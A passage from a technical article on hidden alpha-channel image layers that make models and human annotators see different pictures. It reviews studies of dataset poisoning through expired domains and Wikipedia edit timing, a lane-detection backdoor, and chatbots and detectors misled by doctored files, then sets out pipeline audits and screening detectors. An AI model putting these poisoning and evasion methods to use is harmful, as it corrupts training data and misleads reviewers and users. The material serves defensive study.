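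Buying an expired domain only affects people who download the pictures afterwards. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and recorded the requests. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset pictures they controlled, including at least one from each domain, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests. By this strict test, CC-3M had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least 10. In all, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none because their server answered every request with an error message.

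In the same records, about 77 per cent of the traffic carried the browser signature of a single download tool, img2dataset. How img2dataset handles an alpha channel probably matters more to link-based datasets than the loader in any individual classifier. If a downloader saves every picture as a JPEG, it has to composite the image or drop the alpha channel, and everyone who later opens the JPEG will see the result.

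Carlini and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could do damage without changing the captions. In LAION-400M, they found pictures that were on domains they could have bought and had captions mentioning one of ten chosen objects. They replaced 1,000 of these pictures in their own copy of the dataset. After training, the model assigned the chosen label to the target picture in 60 per cent of cases. Randomly chosen wrong labels would have had almost no effect at this poisoning rate, so the result depends on concentrating all 1,000 pictures on one target.

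#### Does the attacker need a hidden layer?

An attacker does not need a hidden layer to poison most of a dataset whose pictures nobody inspects, and the replacement images in Carlini and colleagues' experiment did not depend on transparency. A hidden layer would also fail if the downloader composited the file.

Poisoning images with hidden layers becomes worthwhile when a team selects a few thousand pictures from the web and asks annotators to confirm the labels. Small, carefully reviewed datasets may therefore be more exposed to hidden layers than huge ones, even though huge ones are easier to poison by other means.

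Wikipedia is a possible exception among large sources because its editors review changes and usually remove deliberate vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues describe a way around this, which they call frontrunning. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its text on a fixed schedule. The English edition starts its copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each takes nearly a day. The program that makes them goes through the articles in order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article and make a harmful edit just beforehand. Editors may undo the change soon afterwards, but the published copy keeps it.

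Some link-based datasets also take pictures from Wikipedia articles. A file whose visible image suited the article might stay there indefinitely, since editors would have no reason to remove it, so the attacker would not need to time the upload. This attack is a conjecture, and it would fail if the dataset's makers collected a composited copy instead of the original file.

#### Changes since the study

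Carlini and colleagues told the makers of all ten datasets about their findings, and report that six adopted the integrity checks they recommended. Three more datasets, released in 2023 after the first version of the paper, had no such check on their images.

LAION-5B is no longer available in its original form. According to *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), concerns about child abuse material and other unsafe content led to its withdrawal, and researchers now use a filtered subset. Many of the links no longer work, so collecting 10,000 usable pairs for the paper's experiments required checking that each picture was still online.

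To exploit a dead link in LAION, an attacker needs its domain to have expired and be for sale. A link can also fail because a website has deleted or moved one picture, which gives an outsider no control over what the old address returns. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that the large number of dead links makes targeted attacks on LAION fairly easy, but in the 2022 measurements the share of domains for sale was much smaller than the share of dead links. Those measurements are now four years old, though, and the domains on an unchanged list keep expiring.

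The share of pictures with real transparency also matters. If almost none of the genuine pictures are transparent, a team can reject every transparent file and lose few genuine pictures, but if many are, it has to separate them from the poisoned ones. Carlini and colleagues counted domains and looked at prices, which sets an upper limit on what an attacker could replace, but they did not measure how many transparent files a collection normally holds.

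A team can check its own data by counting the files that have at least one pixel that is less than fully opaque. Counting all PNG files would give too high a number, since many have no alpha channel or one that is opaque throughout. The count needs to use the files as they were downloaded from the web, because JPEG conversion removes the alpha channel and the result would always be zero.

### Satellite pictures

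In *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems*, Noever and McKee (2025) call poisoning satellite datasets potentially the most damaging use of hidden layers. They reason that most organisations start from a model someone else has trained and lack the resources to retrain or fully check it. A fault in one widely used model could therefore spread to many others.

This article describes itself as a hypothetical tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined attack to see where it might lead. Its results section could mislead readers because it states as fact that a fictional group called KAOS poisoned Google Maps and satellite tracking systems, bypassed TikTok's spam filters in several languages and fooled airport scanners.

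Some of the article's illustrations show responses from real products. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a picture of an airport runway for a mushroom cloud, which confirms that the model read the hidden image in that one file. Nobody placed such files in a satellite dataset or trained a model on one, so the article describes a poisoning scenario without measuring its effect.

An attack on radar or single-band satellite datasets is conceivable because these images are naturally grey, so the colour limit that protects most photographs does not apply. However, outsiders cannot easily get poisoned images into a dataset that an organisation buys from a satellite operator. Datasets that accept public contributions or include images from the web would be easier targets.

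### Driving systems

In Xia and Chen's colour street scene, people see a road sign with a speed limit of 20 miles per hour, but ChatGPT-4 Vision read the limit as 75. Xia and Chen warn that such a file could make a self-driving car accelerate.

An alpha channel cannot make a physical road sign look normal to a driver but mislead a car, because the car's camera measures the light that reaches each pixel, and that light has no alpha value. Printing a doctored sign image or showing it on a roadside screen would first turn the file into ordinary colours, so the camera would record the same sign the driver sees. McKee and Noever list such signs among the possible uses of their method, but the test involved a chatbot and an uploaded file. Other attacks on cameras and signs do exist.

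A hidden layer can reach driving software only in a file, either during training or while the software is in use.

#### Video files: the α-Cloak experiment

Yi and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of files given to a model after training. Their α-Cloak method combines two greyscale videos so that people see one and software processes the other. In their scenario, someone uploads such a video to a cloud service, which passes it to a human operator, who sees a busy road, and to a vehicle's perception software, which receives an empty one. They name Tesla's driving software and Starship's delivery robots as systems that rely on vision, but they tested neither.

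The experiments covered five object detectors, programs that draw a box around each car, pedestrian or other object they find. The videos came from KITTI, a well-known set of recordings from a car driving through a city. Ten recordings served as the visible videos and ten others as the hidden ones.

To find out which video a detector had read, Yi and colleagues compared its boxes with the correct boxes for each original recording. They measured the overlap between two boxes by dividing the shared area by the total area the boxes cover, so identical boxes score 100 per cent and separate ones score zero. They took the best score for each of the detector's boxes against the correct boxes, then averaged these scores over each frame and then over the whole video.

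| Detector | Average match with hidden video | Average match with visible video |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 51.7% | 8.9% |
| YOLOv8 | 47.4% | 8.9% |
| YOLOv11 | 49.5% | 9.1% |
| RetinaNet | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 33.2% | 6.7% |

The reported success rate of 100 per cent means that the hidden video was the better match every time, not that the detectors found every object in the hidden scene. The score counts only the boxes that a detector drew, so a car it missed would not lower the result. Yi and colleagues also report no score for the hidden videos before they combined them, so their results do not show whether the process made objects harder to detect.

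Of the 6,680 videos generated, 6,660 belonged to a different test, leaving 20 for everything else, including the driving experiment. That is enough to show that a detector reads the stored colours, but not to judge how it would perform on a wide range of hidden scenes.

The larger test used short clips of human activities and Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos with text labels. The hidden video's label was the model's top prediction in 71.6 per cent of cases and among its top five in 90.7 per cent. The visible video's label came first in only 0.06 per cent. These results indicate that the model responded to the hidden video, but they contradict the abstract's claim of complete success in all experiments. The paper's text also gives the 90 per cent figure for top predictions, while its table gives 71.6.

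Yi and colleagues gave three videos to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which described the hidden scene each time. Google has since released several newer versions.

Ordinary video formats also hinder the attack. According to Yi and colleagues, MP4, AVI and WMV files cannot store transparency, and saving a transparent video as MP4 discards the alpha channel. People would then see the hidden video too. The attack needs a format such as WebM, animated PNG or Apple's ProRes 4444, so a service that accepts only MP4 would block it at upload.

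#### Training data for driving

An uploaded file is more likely to reach a car's developers than to reach the software that steers the car. Developers train their models on recordings from their own vehicles, public datasets and other material, and people label much of this data by hand.

The file extensions in the public datasets show which of them could hold an alpha channel. KITTI and Cityscapes, another city-driving dataset, distribute their camera images as PNG files, which can store one, while nuScenes and BDD100K use JPEG, which cannot. Camera images normally have only three colour values per pixel, so a file with an alpha channel would be easy to notice among them. An auditor should check each file's contents as well as its name, because some loaders will read a PNG renamed as a JPEG.

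Transparency is more common in material that developers add from elsewhere. They may search the web for pictures of rare objects, such as unusual vehicles or foreign road signs. Graphics programs that generate artificial scenes can save objects with transparent surroundings for pasting into street photographs. A customer or contractor may send in video. Developers expect some transparent files from each of these sources, so an alpha channel would not alarm anyone.

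None of the studies discussed here reports a hidden-layer attack of this kind on a driving dataset. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a closely related attack, which placed a backdoor in software that finds the edges of a traffic lane. The lane boundaries marked in the training pictures matched the ones a person could see, but when the training program shrank the pictures, a different scene appeared and the annotations became wrong.

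The trained model then responded to a physical trigger, an object the attacker puts at a particular place on the road. The attacker aimed to push the vehicle as far as possible from its original direction. An ordinary camera could photograph the trigger, so the attacker did not need to get a doctored file into the car.

The lane study matters for hidden layers because it shows how an attack through training data avoids the problem that defeats Xia and Chen's road sign. The attacker only has to deceive the annotator and the training program. In principle, an alpha channel could replace the image scaling used in the lane study, and it would not depend on how the program shrinks pictures. Colour would offer little protection, because road surfaces and lane markings are mostly grey.

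The brightness limit would still apply: if an annotator views the file on white, the hidden scene can omit a white line that the annotator sees, but it cannot contain a bright line where the annotator sees dark asphalt. The hidden scene would also have to resemble a normal colour recording closely enough for the model to apply what it learned to real roads. Until someone runs the experiment, the lane study is evidence that mismatched annotations can plant a backdoor in a driving system, but only indirect evidence about transparency.

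### Cases outside research

McKee and Noever, Xia and Chen, and Yi and colleagues report only their own demonstrations, and none describes a real attack that used a hidden image layer against a classifier. Noever and McKee recount that criminals have hidden data in image files for years, but their purpose was to carry malicious code or instructions between computers.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real case of web dataset poisoning of any kind, and they looked for one. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images. For CC-3M, they had the original files for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one that met both criteria, and it belonged to a company that returned an advertisement for every request.

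The researchers found no attacks in LAION-400M, but the search was harder because about 175 million of its 408 million pictures had changed noticeably by April 2022. They could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved, and a careful attacker might go unnoticed among so many harmless changes. They also had no original files to compare against, only the numerical summaries that CLIP had produced. If the loader composites transparent files, a replacement whose visible image resembles the original could pass this kind of check as unchanged.

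The closest thing to a deliberate attempt was a protest by artists on the website ArtStation. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* describes how the artists, angry that image generators had been trained on their work, uploaded pictures containing the words "NoAI" to taint future training data. They wanted people to see the message, so they didn't need a hidden layer. The protest shows that people outside research have a motive to poison image datasets and will act on it.

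| Use | Entry point | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter, at use | Picture that a user uploads | Xia and Chen fooled general recognition services but report no test with offensive pictures | Fails if the service composites the file before filtering |
| Content filter, training | Labelled uploads or web pictures | Carlini and colleagues poisoned a safety filter with pictures that had no hidden layer | Effect of grey hidden pictures on a filter for colour photographs is unknown |
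| Web dataset | Pictures that an attacker replaces or adds after indexing | Measured cost of domains and simulated poisoning, without hidden layers | Unnecessary where nobody inspects the pictures; the downloader may composite them |
| Satellite dataset | Public contributions or web pictures | Tabletop exercise by Noever and McKee, with single pictures that models misread | Nobody placed files in a dataset or trained a model |
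| Driving system, at use | Uploaded picture or video | Road sign misread by ChatGPT-4; five detectors misled by Yi and colleagues | Cameras do not record an alpha channel |
| Driving system, training | Web pictures, artificial scenes, contributed video | Lane-detection backdoor that used image scaling | No test with an alpha channel |

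## Testing whether a pipeline and its reviewers see the same picture

A team can find out whether its annotators' software and its training program decode images differently, even without a suspect file. The first step is to list every program that opens the images, including small converters that people tend to forget.

| Program | What depends on it | How to find out what it does with alpha |
|---|---|---|
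| Downloader or converter | The files that all later programs receive | Open the file it writes |
| Annotation tool | Labels | Take a screenshot and sample the colour |
| File browser | Spot checks | The same, for both thumbnails and full-size views |
| Automatic tagger | Draft labels | Upload a plain colour and ask what colour it is |
| Duplicate finder | Which files the team deletes | Compare a transparent file with opaque copies |
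| Training loader | The pixels the model learns from | Print the array of numbers |

For each program, the auditor should record its version, the options in use and which copy of the image it opens. An annotation tool may show previews made by another program, in which case the annotators never open the file the loader reads.

The most serious mismatch is between the annotation tool and the training loader, but mismatches involving other tools can also do harm. For example, a duplicate finder that composites image layers could match a doctored aeroplane file to the genuine photograph it imitates, and the team might then delete the genuine one.

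### The survey of 100 systems

Xia and Chen read the image-loading code of 80 open-source projects on GitHub and uploaded files to 20 commercial services whose code they could not inspect. All 80 projects and 18 of the services dropped alpha. The two exceptions belonged to Google: the chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, composited onto black, and the Cloud Vision service composited onto white. (The paper's description of its test images names Bard and Gemini as the exceptions, but its main table and Xia and Chen's slides both name Bard and Cloud Vision.)

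The open-source projects mostly used OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. OpenCV dropped the alpha channel by default. TensorFlow and Pillow could return all four channels, but the programmers usually kept only the first three. Switching to a library that can read alpha therefore doesn't protect a team if its own code then discards that channel.

The 80 projects include at least 19 versions of one object detector, YOLOv3, and one ResNet project appears twice, so the sample is less varied than it looks. The loading code is also separate from the trained network. If a team downloads a surveyed model and writes its own loader, that loader determines how images are loaded.

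The results are also old. Xia and Chen do not date their tests, but they accessed most of the services on 10 January 2024. McKee and Noever ran theirs in the same month. They list 16 models that, when given a file with a hidden picture of the Apollo 11 mission, recognised only that picture. Yi and colleagues' test of Gemini 2.0 Flash, published in October 2025, is more recent but covered only three videos. A team that relies on one of these services should therefore test the current version.

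### What reviewers see

Xia and Chen's full list of default backdrops also covers iPhones, Ubuntu and Adobe's programs.

| Backdrop | Thumbnails | Full-size view |
|---|---|---|
| White (255) | Chrome, Safari, Firefox, Edge, Internet Explorer, macOS Finder, iPhone Photos, Windows 10 and Ubuntu file browsers | The same five web browsers, Adobe's PDF viewer, Photoshop, Ubuntu's image viewer, iPhone Photos |
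| Light grey (150) | None | Mac Preview |
| Dark grey (64) | None | Windows 10 Photos |

The list does not cover annotation tools, which matter most for labels. A tool that runs in a web browser puts its own page colour behind the picture, and a dark theme may change that colour, so two annotators using the same tool with different themes could see different pictures. Some image editors draw a checkerboard behind transparent areas, which makes the same colour look different over the light and dark squares.

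The 20 people who noticed nothing odd in Xia and Chen's files were aged 18 to 45, with an average age of 25. Xia and Chen recruited them through flyers, email and social media.

The test conditions favoured the attack. The files were small PNGs, 256 by 256 pixels, that matched the intended picture exactly on a white background. Participants had to identify the pictures, and the paper does not mention asking them to look for tampering. A reviewer who knew about hidden layers and opened the files on a grey background might do better.

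Twenty people are also too few to show that nobody would notice. If 14 per cent of people could spot something wrong, a random group of 20 would still include none of them about one time in 20. The study still shows that an ordinary annotator is unlikely to report a problem, so a team needs a test that does not rely on people looking at the images.

### What the common libraries do

| Library | Default | With other options | Transparent formats it read in Xia and Chen's tests |
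|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Drops alpha | Keeps alpha in "unchanged" mode | PNG, TIFF, WebP, GIF |
| Pillow | Keeps alpha when it opens a PNG | Drops alpha on conversion to RGB; composites if the programmer supplies a backdrop | PNG, TIFF, WebP, GIF |
| TensorFlow | Can return all four channels | Programmers usually keep only the first three | PNG, GIF |

OpenCV's *Flags used for image file reading and writing* describes the default mode as always converting images to three channels, but doesn't mention what happens to transparency. An older OpenCV manual states that the function strips any alpha channel. A programmer who reads only the current description could easily miss this.

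Pillow leaves the choice to the programmer, and online advice differs. On Stack Overflow, Jimbo asked for the simplest way to turn a four-channel image into RGB. One answer, with 37 votes, recommends Pillow's conversion function, which discards alpha. Another, with 17 votes, offers a function that takes a backdrop colour, white by default. If a training loader used the first answer and a review tool used the second, they would produce different pictures from the same file.

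In *What is impact on the image embedding result when the alpha channel* on GitHub, githubusersel asked about the effect of a converter that drops alpha. The reply called compositing the correct method but added that the right backdrop depends on the image. Lightrun's *How do we want to deal with images that include alpha channels?* reproduces a similar discussion about torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch training framework. One contributor guessed that the right backdrop is white in 99 per cent of cases. The same post suggests converting an image only if it is fully opaque or the user has supplied a backdrop. A loader that followed this rule would stop at a transparent file with no supplied backdrop instead of silently converting it.

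Torchvision, Hugging Face's image processors and the download tool img2dataset can each add a conversion step after a lower-level library has decoded the file. The result may depend on the version, the options and, for Hugging Face, the model. Most of the 16 models on McKee and Noever's list are distributed through Hugging Face, which suggests that its usual loading code was discarding the alpha channel in January 2024. An auditor should test what the installed version of each tool does.

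### A test file with known values

The test needs one PNG with four large squares of plain grey. It contains no hidden picture and can't mislead anyone about its contents.

| Square | Stored grey | Alpha (0 to 255) | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 100 | 255 | 100% |
| Dark | 100 | 153 | 60% |
| Light | 200 | 153 | 60% |
| Clear | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The auditor puts the file in at the very start of the pipeline, follows it through every program and reads the grey level at the centre of each square. Reading at the centre avoids the edges, where resizing can mix neighbouring squares. The compositing formula gives the expected values:

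| Treatment | Solid | Dark | Light | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops alpha | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Composites onto white | 100 | 162 | 222 | 255 |
| Composites onto light grey (150) | 100 | 120 | 180 | 150 |
| Composites onto dark grey (64) | 100 | 86 | 146 | 64 |
| Composites onto black | 100 | 60 | 120 | 0 |

A program that keeps alpha returns the stored greys and a fourth channel with the values 255, 153, 153 and 0. The auditor then has to trace the file further, because a later step in the pipeline will probably reduce the four channels to three.

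The test needs two partly transparent squares because one can give an ambiguous result. If the dark square reads 100, the program may have dropped alpha or composited the square onto a grey of exactly 100. The light square would read 200 if the program dropped alpha and 160 if it composited onto that grey.

The file also works for backdrops that are not in the table. At 60 per cent opacity, the backdrop is

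B = (P − 0.6C) ÷ 0.4

where P is the reading and C the stored grey. If an annotation tool shows the dark square as 76 and the light one as 136, both give a backdrop of 40, a very dark grey. The clear square should read 40 as well.

If the test result matches the image composited onto black, the pipeline may be compositing onto black, or it may be discarding the alpha channel after a program has multiplied each colour by its opacity (premultiplied alpha). Pillow's documentation gives the example of a pixel with colours 10, 20 and 30 at half opacity, which becomes 5, 10 and 15. Both processes give the model the same numbers, so the effect on training is identical, but a programmer who wants to fix the problem needs to know which step is responsible.

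The clear square can also show that an earlier program re-saved the file. According to OpenCV, its standard lossless mode for WebP files may change or discard the colours of fully transparent pixels. If the dark and light squares read 100 and 200 but the clear one does not read 100, re-saving is a likely explanation.

#### Getting a reading from each program

In a training loader, the auditor should print the array before the code rescales it for the network, or reverse the rescaling. On a screen, the auditor can read the value with a colour picker or from a screenshot. The monitor's settings may shift the value slightly, so the solid square serves as a control. Differences of one or two levels usually come from rounding.

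For services that return only words, such as some automatic taggers, Xia and Chen suggest uploading a fully transparent image whose stored colour is red. If the service returns "red", it drops alpha, while "white" or "black" indicates the backdrop it uses. A chatbot can get even a simple colour wrong, so it makes sense to repeat the question and upload opaque red, white and black images for comparison.

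A duplicate finder returns matches instead of colours, so the auditor can make an opaque copy of the test file for each row of expected values and check which copy the finder matches to the original. If it matches several, its comparison is too loose for this test, and someone has to read its code. Some duplicate finders compare only the files' bytes and never decode the pictures.

The test should cover every format with transparency that the loader accepts. A PNG without an alpha channel can still be transparent, because the file can mark one colour as transparent. Pillow's *Improved conversion from RGB to RGBa, LA and La* explains that Pillow gives pixels of that colour an alpha of zero when it converts such an image to four channels. Before the conversion, the image looks like ordinary RGB to a program. On Pillow's GitHub page, a user points out that widely copied code checks only for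 an alpha channel and so gives the wrong answer. A second test file, with its grey of 100 marked as transparent, covers this case. A loader that ignores the marking returns 100, while a viewer shows the backdrop.

#### A pipeline in which the stages disagree

Suppose an auditor gets these readings from three programs:

| Program | Solid | Dark | Light | Clear | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
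| File browser | 100 | 162 | 222 | 255 | White backdrop |
| Annotation tool, dark theme | 100 | 76 | 136 | 40 | Dark grey backdrop |
| Training loader | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | Drops alpha |

This pipeline fails the test because the model trains on a different picture from the one the annotators label. A spot check in the file browser will not reveal the mismatch, since the browser shows neither the annotators' version nor the model's.

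The team has to make both the loader and the annotation tool composite onto white, or give both programs the same converted copy. Changing only the loader would make it match the file browser, but the annotators would still see 76 where the model receives 162.

If a downloader had already composited the file onto white and saved it as a JPEG, all three programs would read about 162, 222 and 255, and the pipeline would correctly pass. An auditor who added the test file after the downloader had run would report a fault that cannot affect downloaded images, though it could still affect files that reach the project another way.

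A pass applies only to the programs and settings tested. Labels from an earlier project may come from a different annotation tool, and an update can change a loader's behaviour. A team can add the test file to its automated software checks to catch such changes before the next training run. The file should stay out of the training set.

### Other differences in decoding

A reviewer and a model can receive different pictures even when a file has no transparency. Most of these differences are accidental, and small changes to the test file will reveal them.

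Cameras often store a photograph sideways, with an orientation tag that programs use to rotate it upright. A loader that ignores the tag gives the model a sideways picture. The class label is usually still correct, but any boxes annotators drew around objects will be in the wrong place.

Fixing the alpha problem can cause an orientation problem. OpenCV's "unchanged" mode keeps alpha but ignores the orientation tag, as the documentation for version 4.6.0 also describes. Switching to this mode to detect transparent files may therefore stop a program from rotating photographs. Rotation also depends on the decoder. MMCV, a vision library that can use several decoders, rotates images by default with OpenCV or Pillow but never with turbojpeg or tifffile. An opaque image with an orientation tag and a different grey in each corner can test for this problem. The positions of the greys show whether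 a program has rotated or mirrored the image.

**Colour profiles and gamma.** An image file can include a colour profile, which specifies which colours its stored numbers represent, or a gamma value, which specifies how those numbers relate to brightness. A viewer may apply this information while a loader ignores it. For example, if a file declares a gamma of 1.8 and a viewer converts it for a screen with a gamma of 2.2, a stored grey of 100 appears as about 119, but a loader that ignores gamma still returns 100. The auditor can detect this difference by adding a profile or gamma value to the test file with the solid square.

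Gamma can also affect transparent squares, because some programs mix colours by the amount of light they represent instead of by their stored numbers. On white, the dark square would then read about 182 instead of 162. The backdrop formula would give 305, an impossible value, which is a sign that the program mixes colours this way.

**16-bit images.** Medical scanners and satellites often record more than the 256 levels of an ordinary picture. OpenCV reduces such images to 8 bits by default, and Pillow has limited support for colour images with more than 8 bits per channel. The risk of a mismatch between what the reviewer and the model see is greatest when an image uses only a small part of the available range. For example, a sensor with 4,096 levels may save its data in a file that allows 65,536. A viewer that stretches the contrast automatically shows the reviewer a clear picture, but a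 simple conversion to 8 bits leaves the brightest pixel at only about 16 out of 255, so the model receives an almost black image. Loading a strip of known 16-bit greys in each program shows which conversion it uses.

A TIFF can have several pages, and a GIF can have several frames. A reviewer may look at the first page or watch the animation while the loader takes a single image. OpenCV can count the pages or frames, so a team can list every file with more than one. To see which image each program uses, the auditor can make a test file with one page of plain grey at pixel value 60 and the next at 190.

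## Screening image files for hidden layers

A team can use a test file to learn that its loader and annotation tool treat transparency differently, but it has to examine its own image files to find out whether any of them exploit the difference. Reading a file's alpha values takes little longer than opening it, so the team can do this for the whole dataset. Comparing the stored picture with the displayed one takes longer, and running a model on both takes longer still, so the team only needs to run these checks on files that a faster check could not clear.

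Each check compares a file's stored colours (the RGB-only reading) with what a person sees when the file is displayed on a given backdrop (the composited reading).

### Why the checks need the original files

The checks must run on the files as they arrived, because flattening discards the stored colours and opacities. *AlphaAnything* (2026), a paper on generating transparent images, notes that a composited colour does not determine a unique pair of stored colour and opacity. For example, a grey of 0.55 on white could come from a stored 0.10 at 50 per cent opacity, a stored 0 at 45 per cent opacity or an opaque 0.55. If a program saves only the 0.55, nobody can recover the stored colour from it.

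If a converter drops the alpha channel, the hidden picture becomes an ordinary opaque image. Nothing in the converted file shows that the annotator labelled a different picture, so a team can only find the error by comparing the image with its label.

The screening program must also keep the alpha channel when it opens a file. Xia and Chen suggest putting their detector either in the pre-processing code, after the image library has read the file, or in a separate program that reads each file first. If a project uses OpenCV's default mode, the detector would find nothing in the pre-processing code, because OpenCV has already discarded the alpha channel.

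The screening program can also miss a file made for a black backdrop if the library returns premultiplied colours, meaning colours already multiplied by their opacity. The program then receives αC, which is what a person sees on black, so it finds no difference. An auditor can rule this out by running the four-square test file through the program, which should return 100 for the dark square, not 60.

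### Finding files with real transparency

The check that takes the least compute is to decode each file to four channels (RGBA) and record the lowest alpha value. If that value is 255, every pixel is opaque, so the image is the same whether software drops the alpha channel or blends the image onto a backdrop. The file therefore cannot contain a hidden layer, and no later check can rule one out with the same certainty.

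A screening program has to decode the pixels to find out whether any are transparent, because neither the file name nor the presence of an alpha channel shows this. If a file has several pages or frames, the program should check all of them.

The alpha check will flag many harmless files. *Favicon Trojans* (2025) explains that website icons use partial transparency for smooth edges. The paper mainly describes an attack that hides a script in an icon by slightly changing its alpha values. The check would flag such an icon too, but the icon contains no second picture. Changing an opaque pixel's alpha from 255 to 254 shifts the displayed colour by at most one level out of 255, so the threat is malware rather than a wrong label.

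The share of partly transparent pixels can help a team decide which files to examine first. *Alpha as an Efficiency Signal* (2026), a paper on generating transparent video, reports that only 2.2 per cent of the pixels in its collection of game graphics were partly transparent. A greyscale photograph with another picture hidden under it will usually have far more, because most of its mid-tones come from mixing a stored colour with the backdrop.

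The 2.2 per cent figure is a rough guide at best. The game clips were synthetic, their alpha values came from an extraction program, and legitimate pictures of smoke or glass can be partly transparent almost everywhere. A file with few partly transparent pixels may still contain a hidden layer, since the layer may cover only a small part of the picture.

For video, Yi and colleagues propose checking the alpha values frame by frame and flagging uneven transparency where there should be none, such as in the middle of a traffic recording. They did not test this. If footage should come straight from a camera, a team can be stricter and flag any pixel below full opacity, since it suggests that a program has changed the file since capture.

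### Measuring how far the two readings differ

For files with real transparency, the next step is to calculate how much the two readings disagree. Subtracting the displayed colour P from the stored colour C gives

C − P = C − αC − (1 − α)B = (1 − α)(C − B)

Only the size of the gap matters here, so the difference at each pixel is

d = (1 − α)|B − C|

For a stored grey of 0.10 at half opacity on white, d is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, or about 115 levels out of 255. This is the difference between the 0.55 that a person sees in a browser and the 0.10 that the model receives.

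The program should calculate d for both white and black, because a hidden layer made for one may barely register on the other:

| Pixel | Stored colour C | Alpha α | d on white | d on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark stored grey, made for white | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bright stored grey, made for black | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Transparent surround of a logo, stored as black | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
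| Almost opaque edge | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A program that checked only white would probably overlook the second pixel. Noever and McKee made several such files for dark-themed applications in their 2024 follow-up.

In every row, the two differences add up to 1 − α. The larger one is therefore at least half of 1 − α, so every transparent pixel shows up in at least one of them. The difference on any grey backdrop cannot exceed 1 − α. If the lowest alpha value in a file is 250 out of 255, the two readings never differ by more than 5 levels, and the team can pass the file without further checks. A change that small could still be an adversarial perturbation, but an attacker could put one in an opaque file just as easily.

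For colour images, the program calculates d separately for red, green and blue and keeps the largest value. If the team's own loader composites, the program should compare the loader's backdrop with the annotators'.

#### Whole images and tiles

The average of d over all pixels shows how much of the picture differs, but it can be low even when a small area differs greatly. Suppose a grey road sign covers 3 per cent of an otherwise opaque photograph, and d is 0.45 everywhere on the sign. The average for the whole image is 0.0135, or about 3 levels out of 255.

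To detect the sign, the program can divide the image into square tiles, average d within each tile and report the highest average. A tile that lies entirely inside the sign will average 0.45. If the tiles are no more than half as wide as a square object, at least one is certain to fit inside it. In a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a square sign covering 3 per cent would be about 173 pixels wide, so tiles of 80 pixels would be small enough.

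A large difference does not mean that someone has hidden a picture. The program can remove some innocent explanations by looking at the detail in each reading across the whole area where they differ:

- **The RGB-only reading is one flat colour.** This is common around logos and in soft shadows, which graphics programs often store as solid black with varying opacity. A flat area cannot contain a hidden picture.
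- **Both readings have the same detail.** A photograph saved at half opacity looks paler on white, but its lighter and darker parts stay in the same places. The correlation between the two sets of pixel values is close to 1.
- **The RGB-only reading has detail that the composited one lacks.** This could be a hidden picture, but it could also be a product photograph whose background someone has erased by making it transparent, leaving the original colours in the file.

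No published study appears to have tested these rules on hidden layers. They are best used to decide which files get the more intensive checks first.

### AlphaDog's histogram detector

Xia and Chen built a detector on the idea that a well-hidden picture and the visible one have separate brightness histograms. It works in four steps:

1. Drop the alpha channel and count how many pixels have each of the 256 brightness values.
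2. Composite the original file onto each of the 256 greys from black to white, which gives 256 versions of what a person might see.
3. Calculate the histogram overlap between each version and the RGB-only picture. For each brightness value, this means taking the smaller of the two pixel counts, then adding these up and dividing by the total number of pixels.
4. Flag the file if any of the 256 overlaps is below 5 per cent.

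Because the detector tests every grey, the auditor does not need to guess which backdrop an attacker planned for. This takes about 256 million pixel calculations for a one-megapixel picture, so it makes sense to run the alpha check first.

Xia and Chen tested the detector on 1,000 benign PNG files from "online sources like Google Images" and 1,000 attack files, 800 targeting loaders that drop alpha and 200 targeting loaders that composite onto a solid colour. The detector classified all 2,000 files correctly. The lowest overlap for each attack file was close to zero.

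They also argue that an attacker cannot evade the detector by making the histograms overlap more, because the hidden picture would then be visible to a person viewing the file.

#### How strong is the test?

An opaque PNG looks the same in both readings, so its overlap is 100 per cent on every backdrop and the detector cannot flag it. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how many of the 1,000 benign files had real transparency, which Xia and Chen do not report.

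If all 1,000 files were transparent and none raised a false alarm, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true false alarm rate was below about 0.3 per cent. If only 50 were transparent, that upper limit would be about 5.8 per cent. In a dataset with 20,000 honest transparent files, the two limits would mean up to about 60 and 1,160 false alarms, respectively.

The attack files were not very varied either. Xia and Chen used the benign pictures as the visible images and apparently took the hidden images from two other pictures. They also made every attack file with their own method, which is designed to separate the histograms. They say they chose the 5 per cent threshold "empirically", but don't say which files they used. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the detector recognises AlphaDog files, but weaker evidence about files made by anyone else.

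#### An honest logo that fails

The following examples are arithmetic on invented files, not results from the paper.

A black logo that covers 4 per cent of a transparent canvas triggers a false alarm from the detector if the transparent area also stores black. The RGB-only reading is entirely black. On a white background, the image is 4 per cent black and 96 per cent white, so the overlap is 4 per cent.

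Storing a different colour in the transparent area would not help, because the detector tries all 256 greys. When every pixel is either fully opaque or fully transparent, the lowest overlap is within about 0.4 percentage points of the opaque share. The detector will therefore flag most signatures, thin line drawings and small icons on large canvases, but it will pass a logo that covers 10 per cent of its canvas.

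Partly transparent photographs can fail too. For example, a night scene saved at half opacity may have every stored value below 0.5. Compositing it on white raises every value to 0.5 or above, so the overlap is zero even though both readings show the same scene.

The alarm about the logo is a false positive for an attack, but it reveals a real problem. If the training loader drops the alpha channel, the model receives a solid black square labelled with the name of a brand. The team still needs to fix or remove that example.

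#### A hidden sign that passes

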